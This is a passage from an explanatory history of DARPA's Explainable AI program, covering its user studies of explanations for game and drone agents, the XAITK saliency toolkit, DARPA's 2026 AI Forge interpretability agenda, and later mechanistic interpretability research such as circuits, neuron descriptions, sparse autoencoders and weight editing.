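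*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), another of the team's papers, says that an explanation should raise trust only where the trust is justified. If a drone crashes in fog, a good explanation should make its operator trust it less in fog. A higher average score on a trust questionnaire therefore does not by itself show that an explanation is good.

### From common problems to separate studies

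DARPA dropped its plan to compare the teams on common problems. According to Gunning and colleagues, it soon became clear that exploring many approaches in many problem areas would be more valuable. Each team instead designed its own study, with its own system, task and participants.

For the program's final year, a group at the Naval Research Laboratory under Eric Vorm developed an "explanation scoring system". Despite its name, the group used it to grade the design of the studies, assessing whether the task, explanations, interface, participants, hypothesis, data collection and analysis were appropriate. A well-designed study could score highly even if it found the explanations useless.

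About 12,700 people took part in the program's studies. Researchers guided roughly 1,900 of them, in person or by video call. The other 10,800, or 85%, took part on their own, for example through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A local ethics board and then a Defense Department office reviewed every study.

If a team randomly assigns people to see an explanation or not, and otherwise treats both groups the same, a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the explanation. But the teams used different systems, tasks and measures, so their separate experiments can't show whether BBN's sentences help more than Rutgers's examples.

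Each team also chose its own test, so it could pick a task that suited its technique. For example, an explainer that can report how many enemies are on the screen will do well on an agent whose failures depend on that number. A high score for sound design doesn't remove that advantage. Many participants were students or gamers rather than the analysts and operators DARPA wanted the explanations for.

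*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) describes three levels at which researchers evaluate explanations: satisfaction, comprehension and human-AI team performance. Some researchers recommend measuring team performance directly, arguing that users' opinions and mental models don't predict it well. The program's studies offer some support for this view, because the same explanation often improved one outcome without changing another.

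### More trust without better predictions

Charles River Analytics ran two early studies in which people liked the explanations but learned little from them. *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface* (Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues, 2019) tested the team's causal explanations on 22 people who worked with an AI system that detects pedestrians. The explanations increased users' trust in the system and their acceptance of it, but did not improve their predictions of what it would do.

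The other study used the display the team had built for Amidar, the game in which its agent had memorized its moves. Druce and colleagues split 18 people into two groups. Both watched three agents play in 12 video sequences, but only one group saw the explanations. Participants then filled in questionnaires with five-point scales, looked at 36 still images from the game and predicted how well each agent would do.

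Acceptance averaged 4.02 with explanations and 2.67 without, a significant difference (p = 0.03). Trust averaged 3.32 with explanations and 2.60 without. The paper's abstract reports this difference as significant too, but the results section reports it as not significant, with a p-value of 0.058. That p-value comes from a test that counts only differences in the expected direction, and a test that counts both directions would give about 0.12. The explanation group also had about 15 minutes of training, while the other group had less than five, which may have affected their answers.

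More trust may not have been the right result, because the display was supposed to reveal that the agents were brittle, and well-informed users might have trusted them less. The questionnaire combined statements about confidence in the agent with statements about being able to judge when to trust it, so a higher score could mean that people had learned when to rely on the agent. But their predictions were only slightly better than the other group's, so there is little evidence that they had.

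### What non-experts learned about a game agent

Researchers at Oregon State University ran a larger and more careful experiment on the two kinds of explanation they had developed for agents, saliency maps and reward decomposition. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment. The DARPA-funded team recruited 124 people at the university, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. It built its own strategy game because people watching a complex commercial game can miss the decisions researchers want to ask about.

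The agent controls a tank that must attack one of several nearby objects, such as enemy forts. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses them for damage to itself or its allies. The researchers divided the participants into four groups, which saw either no explanations, saliency maps, bars showing the expected reward of each type, or both maps and bars. The saliency maps in this study showed how much each object mattered. The software changed one property of an object, such as its health, and measured the effect on the expected reward.

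Each participant went through 14 decisions in a two-hour session. For each one, they predicted what the agent would attack, then saw what it did along with any explanation, so an explanation could only help them with later predictions. At the end, they described in writing how the agent worked. The researchers scored these descriptions, giving 100% to anyone who stated four basic principles, such as that the agent tries to maximize its score.

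People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than those who saw no explanation (p = 0.005). The published statistics imply a difference of about 23 points, or a Cohen's d of about 0.7. Neither kind of explanation alone led to significantly better descriptions than no explanation. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who saw reward bars did better than those who did not (p = 0.012). The corresponding result for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

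Participants also seemed to learn different things from the two kinds of explanation. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked targets at random, including its own allies, so it still predicted penalties for such blunders after it had stopped making them. Only eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all eight had seen the reward bars. Fifteen noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen saliency maps.

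The prediction results were much less encouraging. The groups' success varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the session. At three of the 14 decisions, people who had seen both kinds of explanation made the worst predictions and people who had seen none made the best. One participant with both explanations tried to reason about the agent's health, whether objects were friends or enemies, and how healthy the enemies were. A participant with no explanations simply guessed, correctly, that the agent would attack the weakest enemy.

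The reward bars did help participants predict one counterintuitive behavior. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to fight, even when a tank was threatening a friendly city. None of its six reward types covered damage to tanks. Many participants expected the agent to defend the city, but those who had seen the bars made better predictions at all three decisions that involved enemy tanks.

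This understanding took effort. People who saw reward bars reported higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps, a medium-sized difference (0.54 on a measure similar to Cohen's d). Anderson and colleagues suggest giving users explanations on request, so that they don't have to work through them when a decision is easy.

The team's earlier saliency study, by Greydanus and colleagues, had set people a simpler task than predicting an agent's next move, which requires a more complete mental model. Students had to choose the more robust of two Atari agents. At first, 21 of the 31 thought the flawed agent was watching the ball. After seeing the saliency maps, 21 said it was watching the hint pixels that the researchers had added. The maps can help people spot an obvious flaw, although every student saw them second and there was no comparison group.

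### Wrong mental models in StarCraft II

Charles River's final study tested whether explanations help people work with an AI agent. Druce and colleagues used a small game they built in StarCraft II, in which two groups of five soldiers defend a base against waves of three enemies. The player can control both groups or hand one to the agent. Players earn points for surviving soldiers and for the condition of a supply depot.

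An earlier attempt with StarCraft II had failed because the scenario required an agent with many subtle behaviors, which the researchers had about an hour to explain to people who knew nothing about AI. For the final study, they simplified the problem and deliberately gave the helpers flaws. In certain situations, the helper would stop attacking and walk towards the enemy. One version did this whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the number of soldiers was odd. The researchers designed the helper to do badly in about a third of the waves so that players had a reason to learn when to use it.

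The participants had played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours. They played alone, then with the helper, and then with the helper again after using CAMEL, the team's explanation system. In the last stage, they understood the helper better and scored higher. The researchers found no evidence that understanding or scores improved significantly before the participants used CAMEL.

Besides switching the helper on and off, some players moved their own soldiers to draw enemies out of the bottom left of the map, so that the flaw did not appear. This is strong evidence of understanding, since a player who merely liked the explanations would not have known where to lead the enemies.

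However, the team's account doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effects. All the participants saw the explanations last, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The planted flaws were also easy to explain, because they depended on things like position, health and numbers, which CAMEL could describe in words. The failures of an agent that has memorized its moves may not follow any rule a player could learn.

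More surprisingly, the study found that people's first ideas about the helper were very wrong and slow to change. Helpers in commercial games usually perform well, so some players decided this one was terrible after seeing a few failures. Others said the explanations made no sense because no human would fail in that way. Some of them had understood the explanation, which was correct, but still rejected it.

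Many players also described the helper as if it were a person, saying it felt overwhelmed or was scared of big enemies. They explained even simple behavior, such as attacking the nearest enemy, in terms of goals and tactics. One player thought it deliberately went after the biggest enemy to split the work with them.

The players had help correcting these ideas. An experimenter guided each of them through the interface, had them read explanations aloud and asked what the explanations meant. The researchers also showed contrasting examples of good and bad play. The study therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the explanations and how much from the teaching. A soldier or analyst who gets the same software without a teacher may learn less.

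### Choosing between two drones

The PARC team had less success with a similar aim in its system, COGLE ("common ground learning and explanation"). *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes missions in which drones deliver supplies to units in the mountains. For each mission, the user must decide which of two AI-controlled drones would do better.

COGLE describes what each drone does on a mission and why, based on strengths and weaknesses that the researchers found by varying the conditions and observing the effect. It also marks risks on a map to help users interpret the flight plans. In one study, people chose a drone before seeing these explanations, and the researchers tested whether they learned to pick the better drone without help. The explanations had only a small effect.

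The StarCraft players had to learn one or a few simple conditions, but the risk of a drone mission depends on the combination of terrain, flight decisions and goal, so a lesson from one mission may not apply to the next. Stefik and colleagues concluded that explanations would be more useful before a decision than after it. However, explanations given before a decision would help with a different task. A user who reads that one drone's route passes too close to a ridge can reject that drone without learning how either drone plans its flights.

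### Reviewing an agent's decisions step by step

The Oregon State researchers also came to believe that how people use an explanation matters as much as what it contains. *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes how their experiments led them to this view. They first suspected that the agent in the tank game was hard to understand because it had no model of its world, so they built an agent with such a model for another game based on StarCraft II. The new agent predicts what each possible action would lead to, and the explanation shows these predictions as a branching tree.

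Eleven people saw the tree, and eleven saw explanations of an agent without such a model. The first group made 48 comments about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, and the second group made 20. Ten people in the first group made at least one such comment, compared with five in the second. People used the tree more, but a tree also gives people more to comment on, and the counts don't measure whether the comments were correct.

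The researchers noticed that participants were trying to work out a method for studying the agent at the same time as they were studying it. They decided to provide one, which they adapted from the after-action review, a type of debriefing that the US Army developed in the 1970s. Their version has seven steps:

1. A facilitator explains the domain, such as the rules of the game.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
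3. Before a decision, they review what is supposed to happen.
4. The user identifies what did happen.
5. The user describes why it happened, with the help of the explanations.
6. The user writes down what this decision taught them.
7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for other decisions, the user sums up what they have learned about the agent.

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested this process on 65 people who had played strategy games but never studied AI. They asked participants to find ten bugs in the agent's reasoning. In one, the agent predicted that a base would regain health, which is impossible in the game. The bugs had occurred naturally, but the researchers exaggerated some to make them easier to notice. They randomly assigned participants to work with or without the review process and gave both groups the same explanations.

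| | With the review process | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were real bugs | 18% | 12% |

The process had a large effect on the share of bugs people found (d = 1.12) and a medium-sized effect on the accuracy of their reports (d = 0.51). Khanna and colleagues say that people who followed the process were almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. The average share of bugs found was about three times as high.

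The review group probably did better partly because they were more thorough. They had to answer more questions and finish each row of the explanation once they had started it, while the others could move around freely. But making more guesses would not by itself explain why a larger share of their reports was correct.

Even with the process, people missed about three-quarters of the ten bugs, and most of the problems they reported were not among the ten. Someone deciding whether to let this agent act for them would still know about only a few of its faults. The experiment also did not test how much the explanations helped, because everyone had them while looking for the bugs.

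## The software toolkit and DARPA's next request, 2021–2026

As the program ended in 2021, the teams handed over their software, data and questionnaires. Kitware, a software company and a partner in the Berkeley team, gathered them into the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK). The toolkit is mostly a catalog of more than 30 separate items, each with a short description.

### What the teams handed over

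The catalog rarely names the team behind an item, but the titles and the underlying papers identify many of them.

| Team | Main items | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | VQA-X and ACT-X; the driving controller with BDD-X; neural module networks | Datasets and models |
| Raytheon BBN | EQUAS, the question-answering system | Demo |
| Charles River | Counterfactual explanations for StarCraft II agents | Demo |
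| University of Texas at Dallas, with UCLA | Cutset networks; Juice | Code libraries |
| Oregon State | I-GOS and iGOS++; the review process for finding an agent's faults | Code and demo |
| PARC | Cognitive models of the AI and its user | Demo |
| Rutgers | Bayesian teaching | Framework with data |
| SRI | Error maps; a tool that outlines brain tumors in scans and explains its predictions | Methods and interactive tool |
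| IHMC | Goodness and curiosity checklists; satisfaction scale; technical reports | Documents |

Other items include a tool for identifying classifiers sabotaged through their training data, and a dataset for checking whether a question-answering system gives consistent answers. A "stakeholder playbook" lists what lawyers, procurement officers, system evaluators and trainers need from an explanation. Its readers are a much wider group than the end users DARPA had in mind in 2016.

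The catalog's tags don't reliably separate working software from documents. One of the thirteen items tagged "Demos" is the psychology team's set of technical reports. The entries also give no date of last update, so a listing doesn't show whether the code still runs. The clearest case of continued maintenance is xaitk-saliency, a package for computing saliency maps, because the Defense Department kept funding it.

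### How xaitk-saliency works

Hu, Tunison and colleagues (2023), in *Xaitk-Saliency*, describe the package, which they built at Kitware. It uses black-box methods such as RISE, each of which originally came with its own code. The package splits the work into two steps that any of them can share:

1. A perturbation component makes altered copies of the image. It can slide a square or round patch across the picture, or hide random cells of a grid as RISE does.
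2. A scoring component takes the model's outputs for the original and the copies and turns them into a heat map. Classifiers, object detectors and image-search systems each have their own type of scoring component, because their outputs differ.

The model runs between the two steps. Suppose a classifier gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.9. If covering the head lowers the score to 0.3 and covering the feet lowers it to 0.8, a simple scoring component would rate the head at 0.6 and the feet at 0.1.

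Fixed interfaces specify what each component must receive and return. A researcher who invents a new way to hide parts of an image can therefore add it without rewriting the scoring, and a user can combine components from different methods.

The 2023 version supported five methods. RISE, D-RISE and Greydanus and colleagues' maps for Atari agents came wholly or partly from the program. The fourth, the sliding patch, predates the program. The fifth, which a Kitware researcher helped develop, explains image search by finding the regions whose removal most changes the measured similarity between two images.

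All five need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they work with any machine-learning library. Rival toolkits such as Captum are often tied to one library. They can also test a model whose supplier keeps its internals secret. But limiting the toolkit to such methods leaves out much of what the program produced. I-GOS needs gradients, network dissection needs the activations of single units, and reward decomposition needs an agent trained for the purpose. Hu and colleagues say they could later add methods that use a model's internals, such as Grad-CAM.

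A user can compute a map with a few lines of code. The paper's example runs D-RISE with 500 masks, a tenth as many as Petsiuk and colleagues used in their timing tests. It should therefore run about ten times as fast, but the map will probably be noisier.

### Comparing two detectors

Hu and colleagues explain the need for the package with a hypothetical choice between two models that detect aircraft in overhead images. One has learned to recognize wings and engines, and the other has learned to rely on the aircraft's shadows. Both would do well on test images that resemble the training images, but the second would fail on a cloudy day. A saliency map might expose the difference before anyone used the model.

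They then compared two real detectors, TPH-YOLOv5 and CenterNet, on VisDrone, a collection of about 10,000 drone images in which people have marked more than 540,000 objects of ten kinds. TPH-YOLOv5 scored 30.8 and CenterNet 25.9 on mean average precision, a standard measure of a detector's accuracy. For sample images in which both detectors confidently found the same objects, the researchers computed a map for each detection.

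The maps showed that TPH-YOLOv5 relied more on the head and feet to detect pedestrians, while CenterNet relied more on the torso. For cars, TPH-YOLOv5 seemed to use the side mirrors more. Its maps for buses, which are rare in the data, were more concentrated on the bus than CenterNet's were.

This shows that the package can reveal differences between detectors that a single accuracy figure doesn't show, but not that those differences matter. Neither detector turned out to rely on anything like a shadow, and the researchers did not test, for example, whether CenterNet performs better when something hides a pedestrian's feet. They leave open whether any property of the maps predicts how well a detector will do on new data. A tester would therefore still have to choose between these two detectors on accuracy.

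Their other example concerns surveillance systems that track a person from one camera to another and may confuse two people who look alike. Kitware researchers trained a small classifier to tell two such people apart, using features from the tracking model, and then covered parts of each image to see which ones the classifier needed. The resulting maps highlighted details such as shirts and shoes, which could help a human operator avoid a false match. However, the maps show what the new classifier relies on, and it was trained to find differences. The tracking model may have confused the two people because it gave those same details little weight.

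### From operators to test engineers

The package then moved to the Defense Department's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), run by the Chief Digital and AI Office. JATIC develops software for testing AI models across the department, where separate programs had been building their own tools. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, an undated company page, traces XAITK from the DARPA program through a one-year project that produced the toolkit's first version. Kitware then completed Phase I of its JATIC work and received a one-year Phase II award of $2.2 million.

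That award also covers the Natural Robustness Toolkit, which alters images to imitate the effects of particular sensors and conditions and so test when a vision model fails. Kitware is exploring how to combine the two, for example by using saliency maps to help explain why a detector missed a vehicle in a degraded image. One technical risk is that making the maps involves hiding parts of the image, which would make an already degraded image even less like the ones the model was trained on.

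On this page, Kitware describes XAITK as a platform for visual saliency algorithms. So the name now refers to a small part of the original catalog, which also included written explanations, probabilistic models and the psychology team's scales.

The intended users have also changed. DARPA wanted explanations for end users, but XAITK offers xaitk-saliency to data scientists and developers, and JATIC's users test models before anyone relies on them.

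Saliency maps probably suit these users better. An analyst has to decide whether to believe an alert, and most of the program's experiments found that maps helped people little with such judgments. A test engineer can look at hundreds of maps, notice that many of them highlight shadows, and then remove the shadows to see whether the model relies on them. This is how the Oregon State team discovered that its X-ray classifier was relying on printed characters, and it fits Atrey and colleagues' advice to treat maps as a source of hypotheses. But the program mostly tested its explanations on students, gamers and online workers, so its studies provide little evidence on how well professional testers would use maps.

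There is also little evidence that testers use them. Kitware writes that XAITK has become an essential component of JATIC, but it names no military unit that has adopted the toolkit and no test whose outcome the maps changed. It describes wider adoption across the department and a move into more operational settings as goals for the next phase. The Phase II award is somewhat stronger evidence, since the office was willing to pay again after seeing the first results, but it shows demand only from the office that funds the tools.

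### What DARPA asked for in 2026

In July 2025, the US government's *America's AI Action Plan* called for a DARPA-led program "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". DARPA set up AI Forge with the National Science Foundation (NSF), in collaboration with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that works with companies to test AI. In January 2026, the program brought together eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies to agree on research problems. The program's agenda, *AI Forge*, came out in June and contains five challenges on interpretability, which it defines as making the behavior, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to people.

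The interpretability agenda differs from the 2016 call in several ways:

| | Explainable AI, 2016 | AI Forge interpretability, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | End users, such as analysts and test operators | Operators and others, with explanations suited to each role |
| Systems to explain | Classifiers and agents in simulated missions | Large models and agents that plan, use tools and keep a memory |
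| What an explanation must do | Help the user; plausible rationalizations allowed | Make claims about causes that someone can test |
| Who produces it | A model and interface designed by each team | An automated system, with continuous verification |
| Measures of success | Satisfaction, mental models, task performance, trust, correction of errors | Benchmarks relevant to military missions |
| Psychology of explanation | One dedicated team | No dedicated challenge |

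The biggest change is that DARPA now asks for causes. It objects that many methods offer only correlations, such as "this feature mattered". It wants to know which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision and how they will behave under stress, so that operators can predict what the model will do. The MIT researchers on the BBN team had already produced causal evidence by switching off units in image networks. AI Forge calls for methods that work on much larger models and remain reliable outside the laboratory.

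DARPA has also changed its position on plausible stories, which it invited in 2016. It now warns that automated explanation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust a system too much. It still wants automation, because experts can't analyze every new model by hand, but it wants the explanations checked continually. The agenda doesn't specify how. If another AI model does the checking, someone has to verify that model's judgments, and faithfulness was difficult to measure even for a single heat map.

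Two of the challenges concern systems that act over a long period. Suppose an agent that manages military supplies misreads a message on Monday, stores the wrong address in its memory and sends trucks there on Friday. A saliency map of Friday's decision might correctly highlight the stored address without showing the original mistake. DARPA therefore wants tools that trace an agent's goals, plans, tool use and changes to its memory. Where nobody can inspect the model's internals, it wants tools that record the system's interactions and use those records to find the cause of a late failure. The Explainable AI program had also explained agents, but mostly in games, where researchers could restart the same situation and change one thing at a time, which is rarely as easy with a deployed agent.

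The remaining interpretability challenge is to judge the scientific work of AI systems that surpass human experts. It has no counterpart in the 2016 call and is closer to evaluation than to explanation.

The mission benchmarks may prove as hard to set up as the common test problems that DARPA planned in 2016 and later dropped. Researchers can test whether an explanation is correct by planting a known cause in a benchmark, as the D-RISE study did with colored dots beside fire hydrants. Testing whether an officer would understand the explanation in time to act on it would take experiments with people, and the agenda has no equivalent of the psychology team to design them.

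### No stated debt to the earlier program

DARPA doesn't mention the Explainable AI program in the AI Forge agenda. It lists the January workshop, the Action Plan and conversations with the plan's authors as the sources of its challenges. The earlier program is also absent from *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA's request for information from universities, and from *Frontier AI for National Security*, the slides of an August talk by AI Forge's manager, Matthew Marge (2026). The two programs overlap in subject, and people at DARPA may well have drawn on the earlier results, but they don't say so in these documents.

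The two programs do share institutions. As of late August 2026, GovSignals, the company that runs the AI Forge website, lists 129 participating institutions in *About AI Forge*, including all seven universities that led Explainable AI teams. This overlap is unsurprising with a list that long, and it doesn't mean that the same researchers are involved. Only US universities and military academies can apply, so Charles River Analytics, PARC, SRI, Raytheon BBN and IHMC, which led the other five teams, could at most take part as partners of a university.

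### Where AI Forge stood in late 2026

DARPA asked universities in June to describe their expertise and received nearly 130 responses. The first round of applications had closed by late August, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. At that point, the website showed no active projects or published results. DARPA's program page listed no awards in late October, and the website's front page listed none in late November.

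In its request to universities, DARPA mentioned projects of up to a year with budgets of $750,000 to $3 million or more, and it set a limit of $1.5 million in the first round. These budgets are similar to what an Explainable AI team received per year, but those teams had four years. The Charles River team needed several attempts to find a game in which it could test its explanations properly, and a one-year project would have little time to recover from a failed first study. AI Forge does offer universities access to the leading companies' models and computing power, which the earlier teams lacked.

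DARPA also wants the results released under permissive open-source licenses so that others can reuse them. Judging by XAITK, a license is not enough, because someone also has to maintain the code.

DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the website's front page, lists the second round's challenges as of November 25. By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Interpretability now has two challenges instead of five: predicting emerging failures and establishing what caused them. The question about scientific work has moved to a new research area called assurance, and automated explanation and agents no longer have separate interpretability challenges. The aim is now to detect a failure early enough to act, find its cause and correct it. An engineer could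 do this without explaining a decision to the analyst or operator who relies on the system.

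## What research on network internals took up, 2020–2026

DARPA's interest, through AI Forge, in what causes failures inside a model brings it close to mechanistic interpretability, the research that tries to find the internal computations that produce a network's behavior. The Explainable AI program had already funded some such work, mainly at MIT. Since 2020, researchers have named the parts of much larger networks, changed those parts to see the effects, and traced outputs back to training examples. All of this resembles work from the program, but only the experiments that change a network's internals have a strong documented link to it.

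### Circuits in an image classifier

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced an approach known as Circuits. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, studied the image classifier InceptionV1. They proposed that networks consist of understandable features, that the weights between features form understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They called all three claims speculative.

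Network dissection labels units by what they respond to. Olah and colleagues also studied how the network computes those responses. For example, a family of neurons in InceptionV1 responds to curves, each neuron to a different orientation. The weights connecting an earlier, simpler curve detector to one of these neurons are positive along a curve and negative or close to zero around it, so the neuron responds most strongly when several short pieces of curve line up. To test this account, the researchers set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the hand-built detector behaved much like the original.

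Olah and colleagues also found neurons that responded to several unrelated things, such as one that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The MIT researchers had reported similar units in 2017, but Olah and colleagues proposed an explanation, which they called superposition. One layer of InceptionV1 had a neuron that detected cars, from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer spread this information over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so sharing neurons lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. Sharing neurons also makes circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships.

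The link to the program is weak. *Zoom In* cites the original network dissection paper, but only among a group of references, and that paper predates the program. It does not cite the GAN dissection paper. In the acknowledgements, the team writes that all its work on InceptionV1 is indebted to Alex Mordvintsev of Google, who helped develop feature visualization. This technique starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the image activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. Bau and colleagues at MIT knew this research too, since their GAN dissection paper cites a 2018 article by Olah, Mordvintsev and others.

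In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match images with captions. Some of its neurons respond to one subject in very different forms, such as a neuron that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. This makes CLIP easy to fool, and it can classify an apple as an iPod if someone attaches a label reading "iPod". The researchers still studied single neurons through the images that activate them, but a neuron's concept no longer had to match a marked area of a photograph. Their 45 references include the 2017 dissection paper.

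### Describing neurons in sentences

Network dissection can only choose names from a fixed list. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) removed that limit with MILAN, a method that writes a phrase for each neuron:

1. Find the 15 images that activate the neuron most, and mark the regions where its activation is in the top 1%.
2. Have a captioning network propose descriptions of what these regions share. It learned to do this from 60,000 descriptions by people, covering 20,000 units.
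3. Score each description d for the set of regions E, and keep the one with the highest score.

The score is

$$\log p(d\mid E)-0.2\,\log p(d)$$

Here p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe these regions as d, and p(d) is the probability that they would use d for any neuron. The second term favors specific phrases. For example, "animals" might have p(d | E) = 0.10 and p(d) = 0.05, while "grass near animals" might have 0.08 and 0.0005. With natural logarithms, the scores are −1.70 and −1.01, so the more specific phrase scores higher.

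On four networks, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 for similarity to people's descriptions, and network dissection scored between 0.21 and 0.25. The comparison somewhat favors MILAN because dissection can only produce short labels, which the test compared with whole phrases.

MILAN also helped repair a classifier. The researchers trained the classifier on photographs, half of which had the correct label written in the corner, then tested it on photographs with random labels written on them. Deleting 13 neurons that MILAN described as detecting text raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, from 58.8% to 63.7%. The gain was 3.1 points when the researchers did not use mislabeled photographs to decide how many neurons to delete.

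The case that MILAN descends from the program is much stronger than the case for Circuits. Bau and Torralba helped invent MILAN, its first step comes from network dissection, and the paper relies on their group's program-funded studies as evidence that the image regions that activate a neuron most reveal something useful about it.

OpenAI researchers then automated the description of neurons in language models. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next one. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, course notes from Bau's laboratory, explain the procedure:

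1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short explanation.
2. A second copy of GPT-4 gets only the explanation and predicts the neuron's activations on other text.
3. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

OpenAI released explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2, and its announcement called them imperfect. The scores were generally low, especially in later layers. In one layer, neurons averaged 0.147 even on a more favorable version of the test. The researchers then searched the same layer for weighted combinations of neurons that were easier to explain, and these averaged 0.718. The comparison isn't quite fair because they had optimized the combinations for that score, but it suggested that single neurons were the wrong thing to describe.

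*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether a neuron activated on all the text that fit its explanation and on no other text, and whether it caused the model to behave as the explanation implied. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the causal effect the explanations implied. GAN dissection had addressed the same problem in images.

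Bills and colleagues' work appears to have grown out of the Circuits research rather than DARPA's program. Cammarata, who had the initial idea, and Goh had both co-written *Zoom In*, and the acknowledgements thank Olah but nobody from the MIT group. The work later influenced the MIT group. Sarah Schwettmann, who had worked on MILAN, co-led the development of MAIA, which Atkinson and Feucht describe as an extension of Bills and colleagues' approach. In MAIA, a language model designs experiments, such as generating or editing an image and checking whether a neuron still responds. For artificial neurons whose function the researchers knew, judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's.

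### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for meaningful combinations of neurons. It describes the activations x of a layer as a sum of features. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ, which is a list with one number per neuron, and a strength fᵢ, which is zero for most inputs:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i,\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

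The constant b is the same for every input. The first part of the loss penalizes errors in reconstructing the activations, and the second penalizes explanations that use many features.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, b is zero, and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for dogs and (0.6, 0.8) for cars. The activations (1.2, 1.6) could mean a cat with strength 1.2 and a dog with strength 1.6, or a car with strength 2. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 2.8λ for the cat and dog and 2λ for the car, so the car is the better explanation. This is how two neurons can represent three features, as long as few of them occur together.

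In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used the method to break down 512 neurons of a small language model into more than 4,000 features. The next year, the company extracted millions of features from one of its commercial models.

These results are consistent with network dissection's finding that random mixtures of units are harder to interpret than the units themselves. An autoencoder is trained to find particular mixtures, and nearly all random ones would be poor candidates. Researchers name autoencoder features as they named units, by looking at the inputs that activate them most, so *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* counts these features as units too.

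The idea has other origins. It addresses the superposition problem described in *Zoom In*, and it uses sparse coding, which the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed in the 1990s to model vision in the brain. Olshausen also co-wrote a 2021 study of the language model BERT that Atkinson and Feucht identify as a precursor of Anthropic's work, and *Zoom In* thanks him in its acknowledgements.

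By 2025, results with sparse autoencoders were mixed. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that simple linear classifiers detected harmful requests better than autoencoder features did, and they gave work on sparse autoencoders lower priority. Anthropic had more success with a variant, which it used to study how a model named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas were active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

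### From switching units to rewriting weights

The MIT group had been testing explanations by changing networks since the early years of the program. Bau and colleagues turned GAN dissection into a painting tool, though each brushstroke changes only one picture. When a user paints a dome onto a picture of a church, the software activates 20 dome units at that spot, and the generator fills in the pixels to suit the building.

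Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, edited the generator's weights instead, so that a change affected every picture it produced. One edited generator put treetops on church towers. The method treats the weights W of a layer as a memory that returns a value v for each key k, so that v ≈ Wk. The key might be the features at the top of a tower, and the value the features that the layer passes on for drawing that spot. To store a new value v* for the key k* while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible, the new weights are

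$$W_1=W_0+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}$$

The matrix C records how the layer's keys usually vary together, and Λ is chosen so that the new weights return exactly v* for k*. The change is called a rank-one edit because each of its rows is a multiple of the same list of numbers.

In a tiny example, the weights (3, 5) return 3 for the key (1, 0) and 5 for the key (0, 1). If these are the only keys, storing 7 for the first key changes the weights to (7, 5), and the second key still returns 5. Real keys overlap, so editing the value for one key usually changes the values for others slightly.

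The researchers tested this on a church generator that had learned to reproduce watermarks from its training photographs. They counted visible watermarks in 1,000 generated images:

| Change to the generator | Watermarks in the middle | Watermarks at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units off | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units off | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one edit | 0 | 0 |

Switching off 60 units also began to distort the buildings. The rank-one edit did better, but it relied on the older method, because its target was an image from which switching off units had removed the watermark. Other edits were less complete. Replacing domes with spires changed 92% of the dome pixels as intended, but replacing them with trees changed only 49%.

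The XAI program paid for part of this work. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021), which Bau co-wrote, builds directly on the work, for example by editing a classifier to help it recognize vehicles with wooden wheels. The 2020 paper also suggests rewriting the rules in language models such as GPT-3.

### Causal tracing

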